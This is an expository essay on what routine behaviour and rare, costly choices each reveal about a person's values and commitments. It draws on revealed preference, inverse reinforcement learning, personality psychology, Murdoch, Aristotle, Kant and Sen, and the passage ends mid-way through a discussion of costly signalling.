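# What rare, high-stakes choices and routine behaviour reveal about a person's values

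## The question and the terms it needs

Inferring values from conduct means working out what a person cares about, and how much, from what they do. Psychologists and economists have long attempted this, and since about 2000 computer scientists have too, hoping to build machines that act as people would want. Most of the choices they can observe are small and ordinary. The choices that seem most likely to settle whether someone holds a moral value are those in which holding it hurts, and these are rare and often unobserved. Some writers reply that ordinary behaviour is better evidence anyway. Others hold that only a choice that requires a sacrifice shows commitment, and still others that an observer can infer a person's commitments from their other values and from other people.

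Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm signs honest accounts on 2,000 ordinary working days. She could have falsified them on any of those days, but she would have gained almost nothing. Then, once, somebody offers her a substantial sum to falsify them. An observer who wants to know how honest she is can see either the record of the 2,000 days or the record of how she responded to the offer. Which one should the observer choose?

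The bookkeeper's two thousand honest days are a large and highly consistent body of evidence, but a dishonest bookkeeper with nothing to gain from cheating would have behaved the same way. The offer tests her honesty, but it is a single event, and she may have been frightened or short of money that week.

A value is something a person cares about, and how much she cares about it relative to other things. A commitment is a value she would keep to even if doing so seriously harmed her own interests. This is close to how the economist Amartya Sen uses the word. The bookkeeper may well value honesty without being committed to it, and the two records may give different evidence about her values than about her commitments.

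### Four properties that come apart

The offer differs from an ordinary day in four ways. It comes only once, and a good deal depends on it. Refusing costs her money she would like to have, and hardly anyone will learn what she did, since people make such offers in private. A choice can be rare, have high stakes, require the chooser to give something up, or be hard to observe. Each of these can occur without the rest, though it is easy to treat them all as one property, "high stakes".

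A couple choosing the first song at their wedding make a rare choice, but it has little consequence, requires no sacrifice, and is heard by a roomful of guests. A pilot running through the landing checks makes a choice on which many lives depend, but she makes it every working day, at no sacrifice, with a recorder running. A vegetarian who loves bacon but turns it down at the office breakfast each Friday sacrifices something he wants in order to keep to his value. His choice is also frequent, trivial in its consequences, and visible to his colleagues. Someone alone in a kitchen, deciding whether to rinse a jar before recycling it, makes a choice that is merely hard to observe.

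Most real cases have some of the properties but not all of them. Choosing a career is rare and high-stakes, but it need not involve sacrifice, since plenty of people take the job they wanted most. A routine choice is one a person makes often and with little at stake each time. The pilot's checks are daily, but they are not routine choices because more than a little is at stake each time.

How hard a choice is to observe also depends on who is observing and what means they have. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, imagine a student who goes online most days to read course notes. An internet company would probably have a record of the reading but would be much less likely to have one of the final exam, even though a hall full of people would see the student take it.

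### Two ways to reveal less

Someone who says that rare choices reveal less about a person may mean that they reveal less in total, because there are few of them, or that each one reveals less than an ordinary choice does.

The claim about totals is hardly controversial if other things are equal. If an observer learned as much from one ordinary day as from the offer, the 2,000 days together would reveal far more. The claim about each choice is disputed. People may act out of character under pressure, in which case an observer should discount what they do. Or honest and dishonest people may behave alike until there is something to gain, in which case a single tempting offer reveals as much as a very large number of untempted days. If that number is greater than 2,000, the offer reveals more than all the ordinary days combined, so settling the question about each choice largely settles the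 one about totals.

### Reading preferences off choices

Economists' standard way to infer what people want from what they do is revealed preference, the ranking of options inferred from someone's choices. If a shopper could have had either of two baskets of goods and took the first, economists conclude that she preferred it. Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1938, partly so that economists could study demand without measuring anything in the buyer's mind. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe how machine-learning researchers adopted the idea, often without much argument, when they began to train systems on human choices.

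The method needs assumptions that are easy to miss. The shopper's ranking has to stay the same from one choice to the next, and 2,000 working days are about eight years, long enough for a bookkeeper to change. The observer also has to know the person's other options. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that people act against their values when circumstances constrain them or when they trade one value off against another. For example, a man who cares a good deal about hens may still buy the cheapest eggs because he has very little money.

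A demonstration is a record of what someone did in a situation, used to teach a machine. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who supplies sample routes across a city. A machine could copy the expert, turning left wherever she turned left. Inverse reinforcement learning goes further and infers what an agent wants from what it does, given an assumption about how its wants produce its actions. The wants are represented by a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the agent likes better. Typically, the program starts with a guess at the reward function, computes how someone with those wants would behave, compares that behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the guess and repeats the process.

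The method is attractive because nobody has to write the reward function by hand, which is hard even for a chore like wiping a table, and because a machine that has the expert's aims can pursue them on streets where she never drove. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the method and an older, related one from economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published real-world use they know of is a Google Maps project. Its engineers used 110 million trips to infer what travellers want in a route, including how they weigh traffic against distance or scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Hardly any of those trips can have had much at stake for the traveller, but that is probably not a defect when the aim is to learn how people choose roads.

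### The noisy-choice model

People are inconsistent. A driver who prefers the quick road sometimes takes the slow one, and an observer who treated every choice as proof of a preference would have to conclude that her tastes flip from day to day. Researchers usually deal with this through the noisy-choice model, the assumption that people usually pick the better option and err more often the closer the options are in value. As a formula:

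P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

P(a) is the probability that the person picks option *a*, and the sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each option's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. With only two options, *a* and *b*, the odds of *a* against *b* are exp(β × (value of *a* − value of *b*)), so only the gap in value matters. If β is 1, a person picks the better option a little over 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1, about 73% when it is 1, and about 95% when it is 3.

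The number β measures how reliably a person's choices follow her values. When β is zero she picks at random, and as it grows without limit she always takes the best option. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) uses β to score an individual's consistency. But β has no meaning without a unit of value, because doubling every value and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. An observer who sees only choices therefore cannot distinguish someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly from someone who cares less and chooses carefully.

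Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, explains why the formula uses an exponential by retracing an argument from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 work. The argument assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the gap in value between them. With three options, the odds of the first against the third must equal the odds of the first against the second multiplied by the odds of the second against the third, while the gaps in value add up. A function that turns sums into products, and that rises with the gap, must be exponential. Pitis notes that the assumption fails when options resemble each other. If a bus company paints half its buses another colour and a modeller counts the two colours as separate options, the formula predicts that some drivers will switch to the bus.

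Researchers also disagree about what the noise is. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume a person chooses what is best for her, based on considerations the observer cannot see, so her choices only look random from outside. Some computer scientists treat the same randomness as error. Both interpretations give the same formula, which Rawat and Rust write with a noise scale equal to 1/β. But if the bookkeeper signs one false page in eight years, an observer who treats noise as error will call it a slip, while one who attributes it to unseen considerations will wonder what happened that day.

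The dispute over what each rare choice reveals can now be stated more exactly, because β can vary between occasions. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that designers who train language models on human comparisons usually use one β for every person and comparison, although people reason worse in some conditions, such as under time pressure. The paper's method lowers β for judgements that look biased, so that the model learns less from them. If pressure also makes the bookkeeper reason worse, the observer should give less weight to her answer to the offer. However, their tests used probability puzzles and similar problems that invite mistakes, which are quite different from a bribe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of human choice that give more weight to decisions people reach after longer deliberation. By that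 standard, her answer to the offer could deserve more weight than her routine work, since she might think about the offer for a week but have signed most of the 2,000 accounts with little thought.

Someone still has to choose a value of β. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods, which start with a prior guess about the rewards and revise it using the demonstrations, leave this choice to the designer. The paper reports that a wrong value can bias what the machine learns. In its tests on small simulated grids, assuming slightly too little consistency seemed safer than assuming too much.

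### One act, many explanations

Even a perfectly consistent person would leave the observer with a problem. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a shopper, Ben, who picks a can of anchovies off the shelf. Ben may want anchovies. Or he may want tuna and believe that the can holds tuna. The act is the same either way, because an act comes from wants and beliefs together and the observer sees neither. This is underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one explanation, and nothing in it picks out the right one. (Values that Ben never has occasion to act on are a further difficulty.)

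Steinhardt and Evans mention two similar cases. In one, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes that she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. In the other, a person takes a drug that is widely known to be useless, perhaps because he falsely believes it works, because he wants its side effects, or because he picked up the wrong pill.

Outside knowledge helps. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the more likely explanation. Rawat and Rust give an example from professional tennis, where researchers could assume that a server wants to win the game, and so could infer from the serves what each player believed about his chances.

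More data of the same sort often does not help. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it, and Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions are typically compatible with any one pattern of behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes up the extreme case from the founding work on the subject, an agent who likes everything equally. Anything such an agent does is optimal, so total indifference is compatible with any record of behaviour.

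The noisy-choice model rules out indifference between honest and false accounts, because under its formula an indifferent bookkeeper would have falsified about half of them. Other explanations are consistent with all 2,000 days of honest accounts. She may care about honesty, wrongly believe that an auditor checks every page, or have noticed that she would gain nothing by falsifying the accounts.

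These explanations predict different behaviour once the bookkeeper's circumstances change. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions that fit equally well in one environment can imply different behaviour in another. They also cite a proof that an observer who sees the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can recover its rewards, up to a constant. The proof assumes that the observer knows how the agent tends to choose in both environments. The offer seems to provide a suitable second environment, but the bookkeeper gets it only once, so her response doesn't show how she tends to choose there.

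## The case for reading values from routine behaviour

The bookkeeper's 2,000 days of accounts show some kind of tendency, which her single answer to the offer does not. There are other reasons to prefer the ordinary record. People may form their values between crises, in which case a crisis adds little to them. An average of many acts is steadier than any single act, and pressure can make very different people act alike. The largest decisions in a life also often express a person's existing values poorly. Most of these arguments come from work on other problems, and they do not all support relying on the same kind of ordinary behaviour.

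### Values form between crises

The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch argued in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) that moral life consists largely of attention, by which she meant the patient effort to see a person or situation as it really is. People attend to things, well or badly, all day long, and in doing so gradually build up a sense of what matters. She thought that by the time people have to make a decision in a crisis, they have already done most of the choosing.

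Iris Murdoch argued against philosophers who put a free act of choice at the centre of morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, she found this picture both in R. M. Hare, who held that moral statements are prescriptions the speaker must be willing to apply to everyone, and in Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that people feel anguish at recognising that their choices are entirely up to them. Her stated target was Stuart Hampshire, because she thought his *Thought and Action* (1959) defended the underlying view of the self more openly than Hare had. On that view, everyone lives in the same world of facts and each person brings values to it by choosing. A person's inner life matters morally only if it leads to a decision or an act. Murdoch replied that people come to a choice with attachments, fears, beliefs and ways of seeing that have been forming all their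 lives, and that these usually leave them less freedom than such philosophers supposed.

Cooper and Lawson-Frost (2021), in *Iris Murdoch on Moral Vision*, give the example of Alex, who passes a homeless person in the street and sees someone who is like her and needs help. Many others walk by, most of them because stopping never occurs to them. Alex already differed from the others before any of them reached that street, but an observer who studied only decisions would find none in most of the passers-by.

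If Murdoch is right, the bookkeeper largely settled her answer in the years before the offer, as she formed her view of the people who rely on her accounts. She may have thought of the firm's creditors as people who could lose their savings, or hardly thought of them at all.

Murdoch's claim is about when values form, and the offer may still be good evidence of what they are. An exam is a good way to find out what a student has learned, even though most of the learning happened before it. The claim supports reading values from the record of routine behaviour only if values are also visible in that record as they form.

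Murdoch herself gave a reason to doubt that routine behaviour always reveals a person's values. In her best-known example, a mother-in-law thinks her son's wife is undignified and juvenile. She suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and gradually comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. As Cooper and Lawson-Frost point out, the mother-in-law may have been polite and kind throughout. Murdoch counted her change of view as moral improvement, although an observer might have seen no change in her conduct. This is a good argument against judging people by a few dramatic acts, but it also applies to judging them by their routine ones.

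### Averages are steadier than single acts

Psychologists had a different reason for preferring ordinary conduct as evidence. In 1968 Walter Mischel questioned whether people behave consistently enough across situations to justify talk of personality traits, and psychologists argued about it for more than a decade. One reply was that the critics had been looking at single acts. What someone does on one occasion depends partly on her, but also on her mood, her company and how she slept. Over many occasions those influences tend to cancel out, leaving what is constant about her.

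Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, tested this with 42 students at the University of Illinois. For six weeks, each student wore a watch with an alarm that went off at two random times a day, and each time filled in a form about how they felt and what they were doing, which produced 3,512 reports in all. Single responses were seldom very consistent. Averages over three-week periods were much steadier, with correlations of 0.79 for pleasant feelings and 0.81 for unpleasant ones. (A correlation of 0 means that one measurement doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.) The psychologist Seymour Epstein had reported the same pattern in 1979, finding across several kinds of response that results became more reliable as he averaged more occasions.

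Diener and Larsen were mostly measuring feelings, and the students reported these themselves, so the numbers say little about honesty in particular. The effect of averaging is general, though, and a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910 gives its size. If any two single acts correlate at *r*, then for an average of *n* acts:

reliability = (n × r) / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

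Reliability here is the expected correlation between that average and the average of another *n* acts of the same kind. Suppose single acts correlate at only 0.2, so that knowing how scrupulous each of a hundred bookkeepers was on Monday is little help in predicting Tuesday. For 25 acts, the fraction is 5/5.8, or about 0.86, so the average is a good measurement even though each act is weak evidence.

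The average measures the person's usual conduct well, but it is less accurate for an observer who wants to predict one particular act. The correlation between the average and one further act is the square root of the product of the reliability and *r*. With 25 acts, the reliability is 0.862 and *r* is 0.2, so the correlation is about 0.415.

| Acts in the average | Reliability of the average | Correlation with one further act |
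|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.556 | 0.333 |
| 25 | 0.862 | 0.415 |
| 100 | 0.962 | 0.439 |
| 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.447 |

On these assumptions, an observer who has seen 25 of the bookkeeper's days gains very little by watching the other 1,975. An average of past acts can't correlate with a further act at more than √0.2, about 0.45, because averaging removes noise from the record but not from the act being predicted. Even perfect knowledge of how people usually behave would account for only a fifth of the variation in what they do on one occasion.

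By the same arithmetic, a single crisis is a less reliable guide than many ordinary days. If the bookkeeper's answer to the offer were the same kind of act as the others, it would correlate with her long-run honesty at about 0.45, compared with about 0.93 for an average of 25 ordinary days.

Which evidence is most useful depends on what the observer wants to know. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, from W. W. Norton, notes that someone who calls a person friendly or conscientious usually means how that person will act in general, over time, which is what someone choosing a roommate wants to know. Average behaviour is the right evidence of what a person cares about from day to day, but it is much less help with her commitments, because she may face only one occasion that tests them.

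Averages of people's everyday behaviour do seem to measure something real about them. Fleeson and Gallagher (2009), in *The Implications of Big-Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation*, combined 15 studies in which people reported their own behaviour during daily life, with more than 20,000 reports in total. People's average behaviour correlated moderately, at between 0.42 and 0.56, with their scores on questionnaires about their broad traits, although both measures were self-reported.

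Averaging is also limited because it cancels only influences that vary from day to day. If nobody tempted the bookkeeper on any of the 2,000 days, her average describes how she behaves without temptation, and adding more days like these would not change that. Answering the offer is also not quite the same kind of act as signing the daily accounts, so the ceiling of 0.45 need not apply to it. Her answer might correlate with the record at well below 0.45 if it depended mainly on her nerve, or above 0.45 if it depended almost entirely on her honesty.

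Epstein allowed for something like this last possibility. In a separate paper on aggregation, he concluded that single pieces of behaviour tend to be too unreliable and too narrow to measure a trait. But he also named an alternative to averaging, studying events that matter so much to the people in them that the details of the situation hardly affect the result. His concern was experiments that fail to replicate, which is a different problem from judging one person's character. Still, someone who favours reading values from high-stakes choices could reasonably say that the offer of a large bribe is such an event.

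### When pressure makes people alike

When a fire alarm goes off, brave people and timid people leave the building together, so their behaviour reveals very little about who is brave. Psychologists call this a strong situation, an idea they associate with Mischel. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018) describe strong situations as giving people unmistakable cues about what to do, and weak ones as leaving people to work it out for themselves. The usual claim is that personality predicts behaviour in weak situations but not in strong ones.

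This gives an observer a reason to discount some crises when judging moral conduct. Suppose the man who wants false accounts also threatens the bookkeeper's children. Almost any parent would sign the accounts. Her signature would show that she puts her children ahead of the firm's books, which the observer could have guessed, but it would not distinguish her from a bookkeeper who cared less about honesty.

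The evidence that strong situations dampen the effect of personality is thinner than the claim's popularity suggests. In *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, Cooper and Withey (2009) traced the claim's origins, examined the evidence, and concluded that the evidence fell short of the claim. Withey had earlier found some support for it. In Withey, Gellatly and Annett's *The moderating effect of situation strength on the relationship between personality* (2006), 418 students filled in a personality questionnaire and then decided how much effort to make in one of two imagined scenarios. The scenarios differed in strength, for instance in whether suitable alternatives were available, and the effect of personality on effort depended on which one the student had read. But the students were role-playing, so none of them was under real pressure. Meyer and colleagues say that many studies support the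 general idea, but that psychologists often treat it as a truism, and that its intuitive appeal may have kept them from studying the strength of situations properly.

Even if the claim is correct, it doesn't give a general reason to prefer routine behaviour, because a situation can be strong with hardly anything at stake. An ordinary day in the accounts office may well be an example. The forms have boxes for the true figures, the manager expects them by five, and every bookkeeper in the building fills in the forms the same way. The private offer comes with no form and no manager, and the person who makes it wants the bookkeeper to break the rules that usually guide her. It could easily be the weaker situation. If so, an observer who accepts the claim should expect her character to matter more there. The argument counts equally against crises and routines in which almost everyone would do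 the same thing.

### Large decisions and existing values

Another reason to distrust momentous choices, whether or not they require a sacrifice, is that the person making them may have no settled values to express.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Big Decisions* (2006), compared rational choice theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She thought the theory fits ordinary, middle-sized decisions but runs into difficulty at both extremes. A post on Oxford University Press's blog, *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"*, illustrates this with groceries. Planning a week's shopping is a medium decision, in which the shopper has fairly stable preferences, knows roughly what things cost, and can weigh one dish against another. Taking one box of corn flakes from a row of identical boxes is a small decision, and deliberating about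 it would be silly. Ullmann-Margalit called this picking, as opposed to choosing.

Ullmann-Margalit used "big decisions" for those that could change a person's rationality base, the beliefs and desires the person draws on when deciding anything. She said that a person opts when they face such a decision and make it deliberately. Converting is a change of outlook or allegiance. It need not be religious, and she mentions conversions to communism and away from it. A person who drifts changes just as much, but by small steps and without ever facing the change as a single decision.

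Each of these makes it harder for an observer to infer a person's values. Someone who opts has to use her present values to choose between lives in which she may hold different ones, so her choice cannot simply reflect what she values. A convert's later conduct may be excellent evidence of her new values but reveal little about her old ones. Someone who drifts never makes a large choice, so any evidence of her values lies in the small steps she takes.

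Ullmann-Margalit reports the case of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. An observer who knew only that he became a father might conclude that he had always wanted family life more than an interesting one, when he had wanted roughly the opposite.

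The philosopher L. A. Paul developed the problem further in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In *Shahar Hechtlinger*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the psychologist Hechtlinger explains that Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can be transformative. It is epistemically transformative if a person cannot know what it is like until she has had it, and personally transformative if it changes who she is, especially what she values. Paul's standard example is becoming a parent, which can be both. In decision theory, a person assigns a value to each outcome and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. That works for a picnic, since people know what picnics are like in the sun and in the rain. But someone who has never had a child cannot tell by imagining it how much she will value having one. If she chooses to have a child, her choice may reflect hope,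 curiosity or what her friends did as much as any settled judgement about children.

Paul's argument applies to some costly moral choices, but many fall outside it. The bookkeeper can refuse a bribe and remain much the same person, and she already knows what it is like to sign an honest page. Hechtlinger does, however, count blowing the whistle on an institution and reporting a sexual assault as transformative decisions, because they may bring a person to a point of no return. She also says that researchers know very little about how people make transformative decisions, since most experiments have used small problems such as gambles for money. One strategy she describes is to choose from the standpoint of an ideal self, the person one would like to be. When people do that, a large decision might reveal the values they wish they had, which their daily conduct hides.

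The economist Robin Hanson makes a related claim about ordinary motives in *Choice At Different Abstraction Levels*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, probably from May 2025. He says that very small choices, such as how to move one's legs or hold one's body, owe a lot to habit, noise and unconscious goals. Conscious goals explain middle-sized choices well, such as going to the shop because one needs groceries, or driving because it is too hot to walk. They are much worse at explaining where people live, which jobs they take and whom they marry.

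One standard explanation is that people make large choices too seldom to learn from them. Hanson doubts this is enough, since many people in a society make similar large choices and could learn from each other. He thinks people mostly copy the habits of those around them and then make up reasons that do not fit together very well. If he is right, a person's choice of career may be better evidence about the people around her than about her own values.

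Hanson's post is a conjecture with examples but no measurements. It also supports the routine view less than it first seems to, because it compares how well *conscious* goals explain behaviour. Hanson thinks unconscious goals often explain large choices, such as going to school or to the doctor, much better than conscious ones do. If a person's values include things she wants without admitting it, her large choices may be a good place to look for them. Hanson and Ullmann-Margalit also both favour the middle of the range, which excludes much routine behaviour. For example, we can infer little from which box of corn flakes a shopper takes, even if she takes one every week.

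### Habit, convenience and means to an end

The main objection to the routine view is that people do most ordinary things for reasons that have little to do with their deeper values. The bookkeeper may sign honest accounts because she learned to do them that way, because inventing figures is more work than copying them, or because she wants to keep her job. Cooper and Lawson-Frost describe Beth, who ate whatever meat her parents bought without thinking much about it. After she learned how farmers keep the animals, the pork on her plate looked different to her. Years of family dinners would have given an observer a large, consistent record of Beth eating meat, but it would have been a mistake to read it as her considered view of what people may do to animals.

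Murdoch's view allows the reply that a habit can show what a person values, if it is partly the result of years of attending to some things and ignoring others. The choices a person never considers are then evidence about her too. The people who walk past the homeless person out of habit show something about how they see him, even though they make no decision. And a bookkeeper who has never thought of falsifying a page may be more firmly committed to honesty than one who considers it every week and decides against it.

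But inattention can have more than one cause, and Beth had not yet learned what would make her care. An observer who wants to use Murdoch's reply therefore has to look at how people respond to small differences within their routines, where habit or convenience would predict no response. Suppose a customer pays an invoice twice by mistake. One bookkeeper notices and spends half an hour arranging the refund, though nobody asked her to, while another files both payments and does nothing more. Their signed accounts might look the same for years. How each bookkeeper handles the second payment is still routine behaviour and takes little effort, but it is better evidence of what she pays attention to than another hundred correctly added columns.

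Even that would not have revealed the mother-in-law's change of mind, because she was polite both before and after it. An observer would have had to hear how she described her daughter-in-law to find out what had changed.

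## The case for reading values from choices made at a cost

The bookkeeper who arranged the refund gave up half an hour. Many people would give up that much for a value they would abandon if keeping it meant losing a year's pay. This is the starting point for those who think only choices that require a large sacrifice show commitment. They can accept that values form slowly and that averages of behaviour are steady, because their objection is that nearly all the acts in the average required little sacrifice.

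### Courage in sudden danger

In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares professional soldiers with citizens who fight for their own city. The professionals seem braver in many of the dangers of war, because experience has taught them which situations are not really dangerous and they handle their weapons better. But when they are outnumbered and poorly equipped, they are the first to run, while the citizens, who think flight disgraceful, die at their posts. An observer who had seen both groups only in minor skirmishes might well have wrongly judged the professionals to be braver.

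Skill and experience can produce the same conduct as courage, so a long record of standing firm in minor dangers may mostly reflect skill. This is a stronger objection to relying on routine behaviour than the objection that it provides little evidence.

Aristotle reports the opinion that fearlessness in a sudden danger is a better mark of courage than fearlessness in a foreseen one. He explains that people can choose a foreseen act by calculation and reasoning, but a sudden act has to come from character because they have had no time to prepare. A soldier who learns of a battle the night before can talk himself into staying by weighing the penalties for desertion, but he has no time to do that if the enemy surprises him.

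Aristotle also concedes much to the opposite view. He attributes the sudden act to a stable disposition, and in Book 2 he says that people acquire such dispositions by practice, becoming brave by doing brave things. So he and Murdoch could largely agree that what matters most happens before the crisis. Aristotle adds a claim about when an observer can see the result.

A choice can be costly without being sudden, though, as when the bookkeeper has a week to answer the offer. Aristotle's reasoning also counts against the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to give more weight to decisions people reach after longer deliberation. A week's thought may help the bookkeeper act on the values she endorses, but it also gives her time to work out her chances of getting caught. If she refuses on the spot, the observer can at least doubt that she had worked out those chances.

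### When duty and interest agree

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains an example of an honest shopkeeper, which the philosopher Velleman presents as a contrast between two men. One gives correct change because he wants to attract more customers. The other would rather shortchange his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden. Kant thought that only the second man's act had moral worth. Both men give the same change, so watching them at the till doesn't reveal which would cheat if cheating were profitable, and this holds whether or not Kant was right about moral worth. Serving a tourist who can't count the local money and will never come back would be a better test.

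In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) objected that revealed preference makes every consistent person look self-interested. Economists infer a person's preferences from her choices and define her utility as a number that represents those preferences, so she appears to maximise her own utility whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant.

On this method, a bookkeeper who turns down £20,000 preferred to turn it down, and nothing records that she made a sacrifice. A reward function fitted to her choices has the same defect, because it gives refusal a single number that combines what she wanted with what she thought right. To know that she gave something up, an observer needs information from outside her choices, for example that she was three months behind with the rent. Sen thought that such information exists and that economists were wrong to ignore it. The need for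 it is awkward for anyone who hopes to infer commitments from conduct alone.

Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. You feel sympathy if knowing that other people are being tortured makes you sick, and you have commitment if it makes you no worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, explains that Sen called action based on sympathy egoistic because the person acts to feel better and would not act without that prospect.

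Sen first defined commitment as choosing an act that one believes will leave one worse off than another available act would. The word "believes" excludes people who harm themselves only because they failed to foresee the consequences. He then widened the definition to include a choice that happens to be best for the chooser, if she makes it for some other reason. The test is whether she would still have made it if she had expected it not to be best for her. Peacock concludes that, under this wider definition, commitment can have any effect on the chooser's welfare, from the best available to the worst.

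If Peacock is right, commitment does not require a cost, and the bookkeeper may have acted from commitment on all 2,000 of her days. Cost matters because it makes commitment visible. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) finds three motives in Sen's essay: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. On an ordinary day, all three favour an honest page, and any one would be enough to explain it. Commitment breaks the link between what a person chooses and what is good for her, but an observer can see the break only when the two diverge. With the offer, the bookkeeper faces Sen's hypothetical question as a real choice.

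Financial self-interest can't explain why the bookkeeper would refuse the offer, but sympathy can. If she would lie awake thinking about the firm's creditors, refusing may be the more comfortable choice even at £20,000. To separate sympathy from commitment, an observer needs a case in which the bookkeeper will never learn who lost money. Sympathy in Sen's sense depends on being aware of how others are faring, so someone restrained only by sympathy should find the offer easier to accept in that case.

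### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people say that no offer would be large enough to make them give up certain things they value. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines a protected value as one that a person resists trading off against other values, especially economic ones. A person with a truly protected value has no threshold, meaning no point at which she would switch from one option to the other. Someone who says she has no threshold may have one and never learn where it is, because most people never receive a serious offer for the things they call priceless.

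Baron and Spranca proposed that protected values are absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. If so, people who hold them would care little about quantity, and would think destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. The rules would also apply mainly to their own conduct. Someone who holds a protected value about forests may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if her purchase would not affect any trees. Her refusal closely resembles what Sen calls commitment.

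The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied what they called sacred values, which a community treats as too important to compare with ordinary goods. Putting a price on one is a taboo trade-off. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues report that when Tetlock's team proposed such trade-offs in 2000, people responded with moral outrage and with moral cleansing, which means acting to reaffirm the value. In one of the team's experiments, participants read about a hospital director who could either save a child's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of a director who saved the child after long thought than of one who did so at once. When the choice was between two children, they preferred the director who took his time. People seem to share some of Aristotle's suspicion of calculation, at least when they think a choice shouldn't require it.

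*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes seven experiments on whether these refusals are as firm as they sound. For the first, Leshner interviewed 50 students for about 20 minutes each. She read out 13 situations, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, buying clothes from a manufacturer that uses child labour, and doctors removing dying patients' organs without consent. For each one, the students said either that it was never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits, or that it would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough.

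The students gave the absolute answer 57% of the time. Leshner then asked them to try to think of benefits that would make each of these actions acceptable, and invited them to change their answers. They withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers, although they could think of such benefits for 53%, so they kept many answers to which they had just produced a counterexample.

Other ways of asking had more effect. The second experiment used a slightly different list of acts and let 50 people recruited online choose among several reasons why an act might be acceptable or not. They said in only 38% of cases that they could imagine no situation in which the act would be acceptable. The drop from 57% is only suggestive, because the two figures come from different people answering different questionnaires. In the last two experiments, people were less likely to claim a protected value when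 the harm was smaller or less probable, although people who hold such values usually say that quantity makes no difference. Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are open to challenge, and that people often express them without thinking of extreme cases.

In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, however, Tanner and Medin (2004) gave people environmental problems and described the same outcomes either positively or negatively. The description changed the choices of people with few protected values, as it usually does in such experiments, but not the choices of people with strong ones. Their values seem to have guided them more firmly than most people's preferences do, though a sufficiently strange case might still have changed their choices.

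Some refusals may also be objections to the question. *What's bad is easy* says taboo trade-offs typically arise when someone asks people to express something like freedom in an unfamiliar measure such as dollars. A person may refuse to name a price for a forest and still vote for a hospital that requires felling part of the forest.

None of these students had to give anything up, which matters because it is easy to be absolute about what someone else should do. While 90% gave the absolute answer about a company dumping its trash in a river, only 64% did so about taking organs from dying patients without consent. Baron and Leshner also note that negotiators often claim protected values as a ploy, since a party that says it can't compromise may get a better deal. Defenders of the costly-choice view can therefore argue for relying on actual offers rather than declarations.

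### Why costly acts convince people

People already judge each other much as this view recommends. In 1987 and 1989, John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued that one bad act can outweigh many good ones in our impression of someone because it is more diagnostic, meaning that it better separates one kind of person from another. Most people assume that dishonest people often behave honestly, because it usually suits them, but that honest people hardly ever steal. A theft is therefore stronger evidence of character than an honest act. The pattern reverses for ability. A strong chess player can lose to a weak one through carelessness, but a weak player seldom beats a grandmaster, so observers give more weight to the win than to the loss.

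Skowronski and Carlston's explanation is about what observers assume, and observers may be wrong. The bookkeeper's colleagues would probably never trust her again after one false page, but that page is weaker evidence than it seems if honest people falsify pages more often than observers suppose, for instance because someone has threatened them.

Signalling theory explains why people believe a costly act more readily than a promise. Michael Spence developed it in 1973 for workers who use education to show employers that they are able, and Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea about animals in 1975. Suppose an employer will pay £5,000 a year more for a bookkeeper he can trust, and applicants can offer to accept surprise audits. For an honest applicant the audits are a nuisance that she would pay £500 to avoid. A dishonest one would have to give up £15,000 in thefts. The offer separates the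 two when

cost to the honest < gain from being believed < cost to the dishonest

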